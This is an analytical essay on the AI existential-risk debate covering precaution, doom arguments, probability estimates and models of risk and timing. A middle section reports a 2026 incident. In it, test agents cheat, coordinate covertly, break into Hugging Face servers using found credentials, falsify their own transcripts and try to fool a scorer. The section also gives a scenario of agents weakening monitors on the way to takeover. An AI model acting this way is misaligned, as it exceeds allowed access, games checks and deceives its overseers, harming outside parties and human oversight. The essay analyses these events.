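Amodei could call for a slowdown without believing that catastrophe was likely. He only needed to believe that safety work was falling behind and that some of the possible failures would be permanent. This argument for caution starts from how little anyone knows. People who are alarmed think they know enough to say that current methods will probably lead to catastrophe, and they have to defend that claim as a forecast.

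### Jonas's rule

The classic case for caution comes from the philosopher Hans Jonas, in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, a 1979 book mostly about environmental damage and biotechnology. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, quotes its central rule: "give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". Jonas reasoned that modern technology can affect all of humanity permanently, and that people's power to act has outgrown their power to predict the results. Since forecasts are too unreliable for people to weigh the good ones against the bad, people have to decide in advance which kind of mistake they would rather make.

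Jonas thought of any action with uncertain results as a wager. People may gamble with their own fortunes, and they can't avoid risking some of other people's interests, but nobody may stake everything that others have in order to make life better. He allowed an exception only for averting a supreme evil, so a statesman may risk his nation's survival in a war against an enemy who would otherwise destroy it. Progress doesn't qualify, because people can live without the greatest good. It follows that no one may ever gamble with "the existence or the essence of man as a whole". The word "essence" extends the rule to futures in which people survive but lose what makes their lives human.

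Whether AI falls under the exception is debatable. Jonas forbids gambling for an improvement, which rules out building AI for the sake of faster growth. The exception could cover people who want AI because they think humanity will probably destroy itself without it, since they are gambling for a rescue. But they have to show that the danger without AI is comparable to the danger from it, and optimists who list pandemics and asteroids rarely try to.

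Jonas also thought that people must learn to be afraid. People naturally fear a violent death, but hardly anyone naturally fears for strangers who will live a century from now. He therefore recommended imagining possible disasters in detail, because people often discover what they value by recoiling from its loss. He called this the "heuristics of fear". It gives stories such as *AI 2027* a legitimate but limited use. Jonas said that imagined cases serve as illustrations, not proofs, so a vivid scenario can show what is at stake without showing that the events it describes are likely.

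His politics have worried many readers. He wondered whether only a benevolent tyranny could impose the necessary restraint, and whether its rulers might need Plato's "noble lie". Dinneen defends him by arguing that these remarks were themselves meant to frighten people into changing while they could still do so freely. If so, readers should discount his warnings, because an author who thinks fear is good for his readers has a reason to describe the future as worse than he expects.

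### Precaution without paralysis

Dinneen credits Jonas with the theoretical foundation of the precautionary principle, though Jonas never used the term. Governments adopted a mild version at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. They agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe.

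The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that a strong precautionary principle paralyses anyone who tries to follow it. Approving a new drug might kill people, but so might refusing it, so the principle forbids both. People who apply the principle usually escape this contradiction by ignoring one set of risks.

Sunstein's own remedy was to reserve special precaution for catastrophic and irreversible harms. In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner set out conditions under which it is reasonable to go further and choose the option with the least bad worst case. He borrowed three from John Rawls: people have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains beyond what the safe option would secure, and the other options could lead to unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner added that the feared outcomes must be realistic, so that the principle does not apply to every tiny probability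 of a vast loss.

AI clearly meets two of these conditions, since nobody has reliable probabilities and extinction is unacceptable. Most of the argument is about whether the danger is realistic. The condition about gains is the hardest to meet, because a patient whose disease AI might cure in five years cares a great deal about that gain. So the principle strongly supports measures that take little time, such as independent testing, secure containment and a workable way to stop a training run, but it gives much weaker support to a ban lasting decades. It also gives no guidance to someone who thinks that both building AI and not building it could end in catastrophe, because that person still has to compare probabilities.

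### The argument that everyone dies

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill every human being.

Their argument begins with how companies make AI. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so they can usually find the line that causes a fault. To make a language model, they have a computer adjust billions of numbers until the output improves. They understand the adjustment process but can't tell from the numbers what the finished model will do. Soares told Mounk that such systems are more like a strange alien organism than a traditional program, and that some of them in some sense know what users want and do something else anyway.

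Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training for one thing can produce a drive towards another. Natural selection favoured ancestors who took in enough energy, partly by giving them a taste for sweet food. When their descendants became clever enough, they invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy. Similarly, a model trained to be helpful may acquire preferences that only coincided with helpfulness during training, and its behaviour would look fine until it had more options.

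A superintelligence with such preferences would not have to hate people to harm them. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials, and with nobody able to switch the system off or build a rival to it, so people would be in the way. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how the machine would win, but they think its victory is as predictable as a strong chess program's against a beginner, even though nobody can foresee the moves. Engineers would not be able to learn from the failure. They can run tests only on systems too weak to take over, so the first system strong enough to do so would also be the first real test. The book therefore calls for an international treaty to stop the work everywhere.

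Critics reject different parts of this argument. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, denies that superintelligence is coming. Pinker, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, thinks such scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. This objection doesn't address Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, which is that a superintelligence would seize power because power is useful, not because it wants to dominate. The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* accepts that a superintelligence could probably kill everyone and considers this the strongest part of their book, but objects that they don't defend the assumptions that lead from there to drastic action now.

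The most important objection is to the claim that alignment will fail. *Against Doom and Pause AI*, by the blogger segyges, collects statements by researchers who expect alignment to succeed. One of them now thinks that aligning current kinds of language-model agents is "fairly straightforward" and that ordinary research has a good chance of achieving it within ten years. The collection also includes a warning that models which keep learning or improve themselves will need alignment methods that adapt constantly.

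The analogy with evolution has a weak point. Natural selection could not inspect a brain and correct an unwanted taste within a lifetime, whereas engineers can test a model thousands of times, retrain it and, increasingly, look inside it. Language models also learn from human writing, which contains a great deal of information about what people want. But a model can know what people want without adopting it as a goal, and trainers can reward only what looks good to the human or machine grader. The analogy makes it credible that a model's goals will differ somewhat from the intended ones, but it doesn't show that the difference will be so large or so durable that nobody survives. Yudkowsky and Soares need that stronger claim, and it is the part of their case with the least evidence.

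Many readers also want to know how software could physically kill people. Noahpinion complains that AI researchers seldom think hard about this, and answers that an AI, or a person using one, could design a virus and order it from a grey-market laboratory. Biologists often reply that nobody has the data to design such a virus. Noahpinion advises readers to ignore them, because experts tend to assume that what is hard for humans is hard in general. Experts have made that mistake about mathematics and language. But the biologists' objection is the same as Ball's point about missing data, and designing a virus, unlike checking a proof, requires experiments.

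### Between the two positions

Several prominent people find the argument plausible at each step but not certain at any. Alexander gives a 20% chance of extinction from AI, according to IT之家. Hubinger puts the risk at 10% within a decade, a figure Hinton called "not unreasonable", according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Alex Turner, who resigned from Google DeepMind over its contract with the Pentagon, believes that alignment research is going better than expected but still puts the risk at 25%, as he told the podcaster Liron Shapira in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*.

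Moderate doubts about each step of the argument can produce figures like these. Suppose someone sees an 80% chance that superintelligence is built this century, a 50% chance that its makers then fail to align it, and a 50% chance that such a failure leads to existential catastrophe. Their estimate of the overall risk is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%. Someone who puts each of the three at 98% gets 94%. Both people accept the same argument and differ only in how confident they are in its steps.

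Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* objects that nobody has any framework for assigning such probabilities, and compares the habit to late-night talk in a dormitory. It is hard to see what evidence could separate 15% from 25%. But the figures are still useful, because a person who says 20% is ruling out both complacency and certainty. Marcus, whom Talking Points Memo cites with approval, says nearly the same thing without a number. He thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon but finds his account of the companies plausible and disconcerting.

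These estimates don't determine which policies someone supports. Alexander expects humanity to survive, but he wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down, which puts his policy views close to alarm. Hubinger still works at a company that is building the technology. Most of the people who gave these estimates could defend their preferred measures on Jonas's grounds alone, since a 20% chance of extinction is far more than a cautious person needs to justify them.

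### Alexander's case from successive models

On 6 October 2026 Alexander published his reply to Pinker. Much of it is about whether intelligence is a single thing, but his main argument is an extrapolation. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and Alexander expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent than GPT-6 in the same ordinary sense. If this continues, the models will eventually be more intelligent than people. He says his argument doesn't depend on any deeper philosophical claim.

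He supports the extrapolation with the record of those who doubted it. In 2022 he debated with Pinker, Marcus and others whether larger models would be much more capable. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Aaronson (2022) recalls that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Marcus had found that models could not say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then another. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes. Pinker doubted it, but GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that models failed to infer that someone alive in the morning and evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that progress would be exponential. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous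 open question about the equations of fluid flow.

Alexander concludes that people should expect each generation of AI to improve on the last, since nobody has given a good reason to expect a plateau just below human ability.

This is a strong reply to anyone who says that superintelligence is impossible or must be far off. Sceptics have repeatedly pointed to a particular failure and then seen it disappear, and by 2026 the burden of proof has shifted to those who expect the next failure to last. An extrapolation can't prove that progress will continue, and a shortage of data or electricity could slow it. More importantly, the reply supports only the premise that people will build superintelligence. Someone could accept the whole argument about GPT-9 and still expect its makers to align it. Alexander presumably has such doubts himself, or his estimate would be higher than 20%.

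### Who has to prove what

Alexander had already argued about the burden of proof with the economist Tyler Cowen. In March 2023 Cowen reprinted Pinker's complaint about long chains of abstract reasoning on Marginal Revolution, and called it harsh but not far from his own view. In a longer post that month he argued that AI was ending an unusually calm period of history, and that nobody could predict what would come next, just as people who lived through the arrival of the printing press could not have foreseen its effects. He thought extinction was one distant possibility among many, so he saw no reason to be especially impressed by it, and he favoured going ahead.

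Alexander answered in *MR Tries the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody can know how something will turn out, it will be fine. He imagined astronomers spotting an enormous alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody could predict what the aliens would do, but it would be bizarre to find that reassuring. He also said he was not claiming to know the future. He put the risk at about a third at the time, so he thought humanity was more likely than not to survive.

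Alexander is right that if ignorance counts against predictions of doom, it counts equally against predictions of safety. Ignorance doesn't yield a probability either. Someone who divides the future into "extinction" and "everything else" might say 50%, while someone with the same knowledge who lists a hundred possible futures might say 1%. To get any further, they need evidence about how AI systems behave and how people respond to them.

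However, Cowen had not quite said that everything would be fine. His claim was that arguments about a radically different future are fragile, and this is a good objection to anyone who is 95% sure of doom. It has much less force against an estimate of 20%, and hardly any against caution, which takes the fragility of forecasts as its starting point. (Cowen has also asked why people who expect doom don't bet against the stock market, but that concerns their sincerity and what markets know.)

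In practice, societies assign the burden of proof according to who imposes the risk. A drug company must show that its product is reasonably safe before selling it, partly because it has the money and access to run the trials, and partly because patients can't judge the product for themselves. Both reasons apply to AI companies, which also impose risks on people who never consented. This justifies asking the companies for evidence of safety, but a lack of such evidence isn't itself evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe.

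### What happened at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face attack is the best available test of these positions because investigators have described it in unusual detail. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must exploit a specified software weakness to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who work for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying its records. They reconstruct what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

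OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to work on exercises and intended to keep them isolated from one another. The designers had not realised that some of the exercises were impossible. Agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software. About 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files this way in less than a week.

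Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred from it that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so hundreds of them spent days trying to fool that check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the simple cheat would have worked. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but would teach the group something.

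On 10 July an agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face on the open internet. The agents hoped that the company's servers held records showing how the scorer worked. By the following afternoon about 700 of them were taking part in the attack, and they had run their own code on those servers. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that this was outside their task and unethical, but most joined in anyway to help their "peers". One agent refused because it judged the activity malicious. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong asked for the agent's name so that people could honour it.

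Some agents also learned to falsify their own transcripts, which showed one command when the agent had run another. Wijk and colleagues found this in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The cases they saw were small trials, and whenever agents gave a reason for tampering, the aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people.

OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes. The company's report covers two months of unauthorised activity, during which agents also broke into OpenAI's computers and exposed some of its internal data. OpenAI calls the episode the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

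### Two readings of the attack

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, was alarmed by the July incident. Six months earlier, the typical known case of cheating was a single agent editing a test to pass it. Compared with that, Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, the July incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within about six months, agents will be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company. They might then recruit newer models, weaken the systems that monitor them, and gain control as the company hands over more of its work. She is not sure that people will get another warning this clear. Mowshowitz reacted similarly, calling the incident "exactly what has been predicted" in Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026).

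Sceptics blame the OpenAI–Hugging Face hack on careless engineering. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says basic precautions would have prevented it. She thinks talk of autonomous machines suits OpenAI because it both excuses the company and advertises its products. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, also considers it mainly a systems problem and wants people to write about it in the dry style of an air-crash report. *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (The Korea Times, 2026) points out that complex, coordinated behaviour doesn't require loyalty or a fear of death, since viruses display it too.

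Part of this dispute is about vocabulary. The case for alarm doesn't depend on words such as "volunteered", which may well suggest too much about what goes on inside a model. Singal observes in *Will AI Kill You?* that the people most worried about AI have always said a machine could kill without malice. The comparison with viruses isn't reassuring either, because a virus can kill millions of people without intending anything.

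Khlaaf is right that proper isolation would have prevented this attack, but that doesn't show that isolation will hold against more capable agents. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security will be enough on its own. Cotra's claim that agents are "50%" of the way to a takeover is also poorly supported, because nobody knows how many steps remain. She concedes that the agents made little effort to hide from people.

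The readings lead to different predictions. If Breakthrough's writers are right that the agents cheated because training had rewarded it, a similar model trained without those rewards should not cheat, even on tasks unlike those in its training. If it still cheated in subtler ways, the alarmed reading would become considerably more plausible. Researchers could also give agents a chance to deceive a human reviewer, or to cause more serious harm, and see whether they take it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to have enough access to trace such behaviour to its causes in training.

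So far the evidence is suggestive at best. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from several companies acted against their users' intentions, so OpenAI's carelessness can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI also disclosed that agents had cheated on tests unrelated to hacking, including one involving a spreadsheet. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research takes this as a sign of a deeper problem in Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*. He may be right, though training that rewards cheating in general would produce the same pattern.

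Wijk and colleagues could not settle the matter. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse. They could not run the main model involved, and they had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although that model had taken part in the attack. Wijk told The Indian Express that the analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning, and Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes the investigators admitting that they might not have noticed if the model had lied to them.

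The attack is therefore good evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that training can produce persistent aims nobody intended. It should trouble anyone who thought models simply do as they are told. It is much weaker evidence about whether engineers can correct those aims, the point on which Yudkowsky and Soares most need support.

### Long chains and unfalsifiable claims

In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of their book for Reason magazine, Chilson (2026) complains that they support an extraordinary claim with a "daisy chain" of thought instead of extraordinary evidence. The complaint is fair if the argument needs every step to be true, but some arguments for doom don't. In *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?*, Shapira (2026) defends three claims: that vastly superhuman AI is coming soon, that its makers will fail to align the first such systems, and that the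 outcome would be lethal even if they succeeded. His conclusion can still hold if one of the last two claims is wrong. Suppose alignment fails half the time and failure is always fatal, while success still ends badly in 30% of cases. The risk once such AI exists is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 65%, compared with 50% from failed alignment alone.

Shapira's case still depends on such AI coming soon. One challenger in the audience suggested that it might require more electricity than the Earth can provide. Shapira replied that the human brain runs on 20 watts. That shows that human-level intelligence doesn't need much power, but not that engineers will soon build anything as efficient. Another challenger expected the warnings themselves to persuade humanity to hold back. Shapira answered that humanity is generally insane, which expresses pessimism more than it argues for it.

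Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu work at Mechanize, a company whose critics tell them that its work will destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they object that no observation could prove those critics wrong. They say the critics count a model's misbehaviour as confirmation, but can explain good behaviour by saying that the model is pretending or isn't yet capable enough to be dangerous. One reader replied that it is unreasonable to accept only empirical evidence and refuse to engage with an argument.

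The reader has a point, because nobody can run the decisive experiment and survive to report the result. Engineers rely on theory when a full test would be too destructive. But a theory that fits every possible observation can't gain support from any of them. If good behaviour by a model would not lower someone's estimate of the risk, then bad behaviour should not raise it. So people who cite the Hugging Face attack as evidence for alarm should say what would have counted as evidence against it. For example, researchers might learn to read a model's aims directly from its internal workings, and then predict correctly, over several generations, how new models will behave in situations their makers never tested. Yudkowsky would probably still want to stop, but someone who puts the risk at 20% should then lower that estimate a lot.

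### Extreme measures and violence

The remaining objection is that people who believe the alarm might support harsh measures or turn to violence. According to Noahpinion, Bernie Sanders is drafting a bill that would ban superintelligence and punish work on it with 20 years in prison. In a 2023 article for Time magazine, Yudkowsky wrote that governments enforcing a worldwide ban should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. In *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs*, Shapira says the attacker had joined the online forum of PauseAI, a protest group that Shapira belongs to, and had posted about 30 messages there. Shapira says that when some of the messages hinted that the attacker might take matters into his own hands, other members told him that this was not what they did.

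Shapira's guest, the short seller Steven Balik, blamed Yudkowsky's rhetoric. But Yudkowsky was describing how states might enforce a treaty, which is different from inviting individuals to attack anyone. States already enforce most laws with at least the threat of force. Still, a treaty backed by airstrikes could start a war between nuclear powers, and anyone who proposes one has to take that danger into account.

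What an unstable listener does after hearing a warning doesn't affect whether the warning is true. But a person certain of doom might conclude that violence was justified. The better reply to that person is that violence would not prevent the disaster, since pointing out that it is illegal isn't enough. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide treaty because stopping one company leaves its rivals free to continue, and an attack on one executive would not stop even his own company. It would also make the public less willing to listen to the people asking for a treaty.

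## Which mistake would cost more

Optimists and people alarmed about AI both have to allow for being wrong. A society can hold back a technology that would have been safe, or press ahead with one that turns out to be lethal. If the second mistake would do much more harm than the first, people can reasonably take precautions against a catastrophe they don't expect.

How small a risk justifies a precaution depends on four numbers. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe without the precaution, *L* the loss a catastrophe would cause, *r* the share of the risk that the precaution removes, and *C* its cost, in the same units as *L*. Without the precaution, the expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) is *p* × *L*. With it, the probability falls to *p* × (1 − *r*), but people also pay *C*, whether or not there was ever any danger. Caution is therefore cheaper on average when

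*p* × *L* > *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L* + *C*, which simplifies to *p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose the loss from a catastrophe would be 100 times the loss from taking the precaution, so *L* = 100 and *C* = 1, and the precaution removes a fifth of the risk, so *r* = 0.2. The precaution is then worth taking when *p*, the probability of catastrophe, is above 1 ÷ (0.2 × 100), or 5%. Someone who puts the risk at 4% should decline the precaution and someone who puts it at 6% should accept it, though both think catastrophe very unlikely.

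| Change to the example | Caution pays when *p* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Catastrophe is ten times worse (*L* = 1,000) | 0.5% |
| Precaution costs five times as much (*C* = 5) | 25% |
| Precaution removes four-fifths of the risk (*r* = 0.8) | 1.25% |
| Precaution removes one-fiftieth of the risk (*r* = 0.02) | 50% |

Public argument is mostly about *p*, and opinions on it differ enormously. When the Forecasting Research Institute brought sceptical and worried forecasters together, the sceptics' median estimate was 0.12% and the worried group's was 20%. With *L* = 100 and *r* = 0.2, the sceptics should accept a precaution that costs up to 0.024, and the worried group one that costs up to 4. Both should support measures below the lower limit and reject those above the higher one. They disagree about everything in between, and the higher limit is more than 160 times the lower.

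But a tenfold disagreement about *r* matters just as much as one about *p*. Two researchers might both put the risk at 10% but disagree about how much of it a pause by American companies would remove. One thinks it would remove a fifth. The other thinks it would remove a fiftieth, because foreign rivals would build the same system a few months later. At the costs in the example, the first should support the pause and the second should oppose it. This may partly explain why many researchers in the AI Impacts survey saw a substantial risk and still did not want slower progress.

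A precaution can increase the danger. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. If people pause too early and see no benefit, they may refuse to pause later, when it would help. If a measure increases the danger, *r* is negative and no value of *p* can justify it. A person who is certain of doom then has the strongest reason to oppose it.

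### Alarms that are usually false

Animals face a similar decision about when to be afraid. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse compares defences such as fear and vomiting to a smoke detector. A detector sensitive enough to catch every fire will also go off when someone burns the toast, and people put up with this because a missed fire does far more harm than a false alarm.

Suppose that running from a rustle in the grass uses 100 calories, and that staying put when the rustle is a lion does an animal as much harm as losing 100,000. Running removes the whole risk, so *r* is 1, and the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above one in a thousand. If it runs from rustles just over this threshold, about 999 in 1,000 of those alarms will be false, but running will still be the best policy.

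The psychologists Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle describe a general version of this idea, called error management theory. When the truth is uncertain and one kind of error is more harmful than the other, natural selection should favour a bias towards the less harmful error, even if the bias produces more errors in total. For example, people tend to hear an approaching sound as closer than it is, which gives them extra time to get out of the way.

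Sometimes being too hopeful is the less harmful error. If a failed attempt does little harm and success would be worth a great deal, a person who overrates her chances and keeps trying can do better than a realist who gives up. Haselton and Nettle called their 2006 paper *The Paranoid Optimist* because they expected the same person to be too fearful about some things and too hopeful about others. In AI, hope is the better bias for someone using a model to search for new drugs, because most failed candidates waste only some laboratory time, while someone deciding whether to give a new model access to the open internet should lean towards fear.

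The theory explains why a biased judgement can serve an animal well, but people don't have to believe anything false to act cautiously. The researchers Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson pointed out in 2010 that someone with an accurate estimate can get the same benefit by acting at a lower probability. A householder can insure a house against fire without believing that it will burn down. Natural selection also adjusted the fear of lions over a very large number of encounters, and it has had no chance to do this with AI. False alarms can do more harm as they accumulate. People take the battery out of a smoke detector that goes off every day, so a campaigner who raises the alarm at every new model should include in *C* the chance that nobody will listen to the next warning.

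### How much risk would growth justify?

The threshold rule treats every unit of gain or loss as equally important. Most people are risk averse, meaning they prefer a surer outcome to a gamble with the same or a better average result. They would not bet everything they own on a coin toss, even if winning would slightly more than double their money, because the second million improves a life less than the first.

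In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) works out what this implies for AI. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction, a figure Jones admits he made up. As people get richer, they value staying alive more and further riches less, so at some point they should switch the AI off. They should do so once a year of life is worth *g*/*δ* times a year's consumption, where *g* is the growth rate and *δ* is the yearly risk. In this model, that is ten times. In the United States, a year of life is currently worth about $250,000, or six times average consumption.

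How long people should run the AI depends on their risk aversion, which Jones calls *γ*. When *γ* is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. People should then run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. When *γ* is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never switch the AI on, even when *γ* is 1.

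In his second model, people choose once between adopting AI, with a one-off risk of extinction, and never adopting it. The table gives the highest risk they should accept. "Longer lives" means AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| Risk aversion (*γ*) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
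|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When *γ* is 2, turning down infinite wealth because of an 8% risk makes sense in Jones's model, because wealth can add only a limited amount to well-being. Jones in effect measures well-being as 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption and today's average is 1. Well-being is therefore 6 today and could never exceed 7, however rich people became. If incomes would otherwise stand still, risking 6 for a chance of 7 makes sense only if the risk is below one in seven, or about 14%. Because incomes would also grow by 2% a year without AI, the limit is half that, 7.1%.

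Longer lives change the answer because Jones weighs the years of life gained against the years lost to extinction. Extra money adds little to the well-being of someone already rich, but in his model a second century of life is as good as the first, apart from a discount for being further in the future. So even very risk-averse people should accept about a 25% risk of extinction if AI would double their lifespans. People who doubt that a second century would be worth as much should accept less.

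Jones offers these numbers only as illustrations, but they show that people can agree on the probability of extinction and still disagree about whether to take the risk. The median respondent in the 2023 AI Impacts survey put that probability at 5%. If AI brought growth but didn't lengthen lives, a 5% risk would be acceptable to someone whose *γ* is 1 and just too high for someone whose *γ* is 2. Poor people should generally accept more risk than rich people, since extra income would do more for them. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the first is much worse because extinction would also end human history, so they should set their limits lower than his.

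### Bostrom's case for speed

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many people to take extinction by AI seriously, so his 2026 paper came as a surprise. He argues that building superintelligence is more like having a dangerous operation for an otherwise fatal disease than like playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves radically.

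He considers only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries about 0.07% of healthy 20-year-olds die each year, and at that rate the average person would live for another 1,400 years. If superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, launching it increases average life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true whenever *x* is below 97%.

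That figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead of 40, the same calculation would put the limit at 33%. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* notes that Bostrom has offered no clinical evidence for such lifespans. If a safe superintelligence had a 10% chance of delivering the 1,400 years, and people otherwise lived no longer than now, the limit would fall to 77%. With a 1% chance, it would fall to 25%.

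Nobody has to choose between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom also asks how long it is worth waiting while researchers make the system safer. Let *p*₀ be the risk today and *s* the rate at which safety work shrinks it. Let *m*₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying before superintelligence arrives (1 in 40) and *m*₁ the chance afterwards (1 in 1,400). The delay that maximises life expectancy is

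(1/*s*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *s*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. In other words, people should wait for as long as another year of safety work would save more lives than ordinary causes of death would take in that year. The next table applies the formula to an initial risk of 50%.

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
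| 1% | none | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

If the initial risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, the best delay is only eight months. If the initial risk is 5%, the best delay is zero.

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. Caring less about the distant future lengthens the best delay, and expecting a much better life after superintelligence usually shortens it. He also allows for people valuing later years less than earlier ones, but uses a gentle curve from health economics, with a *γ* of 0.26. On that curve, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40, rather than 35 times, so the 97% limit falls only to about 93%. Jones's much steeper curves apply to money, which largely explains why the two models give such different impressions.

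In a more elaborate version of the model, safety work speeds up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can test the system itself and use it to help them. The easy safety improvements run out after a year or so. The best plan, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is often to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

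One of Bostrom's simplifications overstates the harm of delay. His formula uses a yearly death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5%, but 170,000 deaths a day amount to less than 0.8% of the world's population each year. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, using 0.75% instead lowers the risk at which people should stop waiting from 19% to about 6%. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the correction is largest for short delays, which are the ones Bostrom mostly recommends.

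Zvi Mowshowitz headed his discussion "A Very Bad Paper" and called it highly disappointing. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects most strongly to the decision to leave out future generations, whose interests were central to Bostrom's earlier work. Häggström, like most people, cares what happens to people after his death, and the model gives this no weight. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like these odds. He expects that most would find it absurd to be asked what risk of being killed in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, and that they would not answer even 1%. He says that nobody should launch a superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and that Bostrom never mentions consent.

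In a foreword to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks readers not to fixate on the numbers. He says he had planned a second analysis that would aim to minimise existential risk, but that it might never get done. In the paper itself, he denies that his models imply any particular policy. Häggström thinks such disclaimers let Bostrom promote a reckless conclusion without having to defend it.

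Häggström is right that leaving out future generations decides the result. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if they count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people who want to survive should accept even more. Bostrom's later paper is best read as a calculation of what such people would want. It is a good reply to anyone who thinks delay is harmless, but it gives little reason to think that humanity as a whole should hurry.

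The objection about consent is harder to apply. Nobody has consented to a launch, but elderly and seriously ill people have not consented to a delay either, and Bostrom points out that they would lose most from it. Still, most legal systems treat exposing people to a new danger as worse than failing to rescue them from a disease.

### What waiting can teach

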